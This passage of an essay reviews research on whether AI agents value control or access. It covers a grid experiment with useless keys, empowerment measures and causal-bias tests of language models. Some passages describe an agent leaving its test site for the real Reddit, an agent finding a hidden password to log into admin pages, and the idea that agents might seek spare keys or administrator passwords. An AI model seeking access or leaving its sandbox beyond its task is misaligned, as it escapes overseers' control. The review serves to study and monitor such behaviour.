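People often write about wanting to make their own decisions, so a language model that predicts their writing well has to capture that wish in some form. The model itself would value control only if the wish carried over from predicting what people do to choosing its own actions as an agent, and survived the later training that makes models more helpful.

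Heylighen agrees that language models pick up human values from text. A model asked to finish a sentence about killing innocent people will condemn the killing, because that is how people usually finish such sentences. He calls the results "acquired preferences", in contrast to the inherent values of a creature that has to keep itself alive. In his view, humans want power because their ancestors competed for resources, whereas developers and users select AI systems for usefulness. He therefore sees no reason for a language model to want domination.

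But if a model can learn a sense of fairness from text, it can presumably learn a liking for choice too. That preference could affect what an agent does even if the model has no life to protect. Heylighen argues that models choose steps that are plausible in context, and that these will mostly be ethical because people mostly write approvingly of ethical plans. This might rule out a plan to seize power, but many ways of gaining control are ordinary. People who write about their projects describe asking for a bigger budget, keeping a spare key or getting an administrator's password, and a model that chooses plausible steps could choose any of these.

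Heylighen argues from how models learn and does not measure what they prefer. A researcher could measure models' preferences with the equally liked lotteries that Freundt and colleagues used on people. The task would have to be unfamiliar, since a model that has read about such experiments might reproduce the published results.

### The key that opened nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that resembles devaluation. GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, had to move through a grid one square at a time to reach a goal. The model could see the whole grid as text, and the prompt explained the symbols for keys and doors.

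In some grids, the agent needed a key to open a locked door that blocked the way. In others, the researchers removed the door but left the key. A third kind had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The researchers compared these grids with identical ones that had no key.

| Grid | Runs that reached the goal | Moves on a shortest path | Runs that collected the key |
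|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| Two routes, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| Two routes, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | |

The agent always fetched the key when it needed it and mostly ignored it when it didn't. Some of the 17% may have been accidents, since the agent picked up the key whenever it stepped on the key's square, which might lie on the shortest path. But 75% of the agent's few wrong moves in these grids went towards the key, when chance would probably give closer to half.

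In the grids with two routes, the agent collected the useless key about two thirds of the time. An agent with no preference for the key would do so about half the time, unless it already favoured that side of the grid. Arghal and colleagues also report that the key lowered the success rate, but the drop of about four runs in 100 could easily be chance.

The agent might have a cached value for access that persists when access is useless. Arghal and colleagues suggest instead that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt. The key would then be a learned cue, like the coloured squares that prompted people to press the space bar even when waiting earned more. This explanation is simpler because the model's training data presumably included a lot about keys in games. A cached value for access also requires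 that training rewarded the model for gaining access to many different things.

The agent may also have misread the grid. In grids without keys, the researchers trained a separate program to reconstruct the agent's picture of the grid from its internal activity. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. If the agent's picture was so blurred that it confused the key with the goal, it might head for the key without valuing keys at all.

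A few changes to the grids would help to separate a learned cue from a cached value for access.

| Change | If the key is a learned cue | If access has a cached value |
|---|---|---|
| Give the key a made-up name and explain that it opens doors, but include no doors | The attraction mostly disappears | The attraction remains |
| Replace the key with a treasure chest that does nothing | The chest attracts the agent too | The chest has little attraction |
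| Offer two equally short routes, one with more side exits | No preference | The agent prefers the route with more exits |

The first change borrows from Tiny Pixels, where players stopped favouring empowering elements once the names meant nothing to them.

### Estimating control without valuing it

A learned agent may need to know how much control it has even if it doesn't value control. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* gives the example of a tennis player whose serves keep going wrong. She should practise more if the problem is her technique, but practice won't help if the problem is the wind.

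An agent's score alone may not show whether it lacks knowledge or control. Suppose two agents each face two buttons, one of which always wins. The first agent hasn't learned which button wins, so it presses the right one half the time. The second always presses the right one, but the machine registers one of the two at random. Both agents win half the time, but the first should keep learning and the second should stop trying. They can tell their situations apart only by checking whether the machine registered the button they pressed.

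In a March 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield trained people and neural networks on a task where earning rewards required adapting to changes in how much control they had. The networks could solve it only when they were designed to predict their own action errors, the mismatches between what they expected an action to do and what happened. The two-button example suggests why this might help, since these errors carry information about control that rewards alone may not.

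Networks with this ability adapted to changes in control much as people did. The behaviour of networks trained to overestimate or underestimate control partly matched that of people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits. Misjudging control is enough to produce some of this behaviour in a network, though people may develop it for other reasons.

These results concern how the networks estimate control, not whether they value it. The networks needed an estimate of control to earn rewards. If they valued control, they would give up some reward to keep it.

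In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave three language models a version of the contingency task. Each model read lists of 20 to 100 patients, some of whom had taken a medicine, and rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Patients recovered equally often with and without it. Across 1,000 lists, each rated ten times, the average rating was 76 for GPT-4o-mini, 41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini gave zero about a fifth of the time, Claude less than 5% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini never.

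Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that language models reproduce causal language without understanding causes. The ratings are limited support for this conclusion, because people also give ratings above zero in such tasks and the study had no human participants for comparison. The researchers acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and they suggest that later studies ask models to reason step by step. Newer models than the three tested may do better. The models judged a medicine that other people had taken. To test for an illusion of control, a model would have to judge the effects of its own actions.

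Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured how much influence agents have over their surroundings, to gauge their capability without setting them particular goals. Their "effective empowerment" is the information that an agent's actual choices carry about later situations, so it is closer to transfer entropy than to channel capacity. Neural networks estimate it from records of what the agent saw and did, by comparing predictions of later situations that use the agent's action as an input with predictions that don't.

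In two puzzles small enough for the true values to be calculated directly, the estimates followed those values closely, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, agents that reasoned step by step before acting scored 0.29 bits, compared with 0.09 for agents that didn't. On simulated websites, agents with higher scores tended to do better at their tasks on three of the four kinds of site, but the correlation across all the sites was only 0.39.

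The failures show that control over the environment can be useless for the task. One model scored well on a discussion site partly because it left the test site for other websites, such as the real Reddit, in 40% of its runs. In a customer-service test where every model did badly, smaller models scored higher than larger ones because their made-up, invalid commands produced many different error messages. Song and colleagues add that one strong job offer can be worth more than several poor ones.

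They also tested whether the measure could detect an agent gaining access. They removed the automatic login from the administration pages of a simulated shop, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and enter them. GPT-4o managed this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and failed when it couldn't. Estimated empowerment averaged 0.27 bits when the agent typed valid login details and −0.09 when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information can't be negative, so the negative estimate reflects errors in the approximation.

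Song and colleagues suggest using such jumps to spot agents that are gaining more access than intended. Such a monitor could detect that an agent had gained access, but not why it had sought access. In this experiment the reason was obvious, because the agent couldn't do its tasks without logging in. To test whether agents value access, researchers could leave the password where it was, set tasks that don't require logging in, and count how often the agent logs in anyway.
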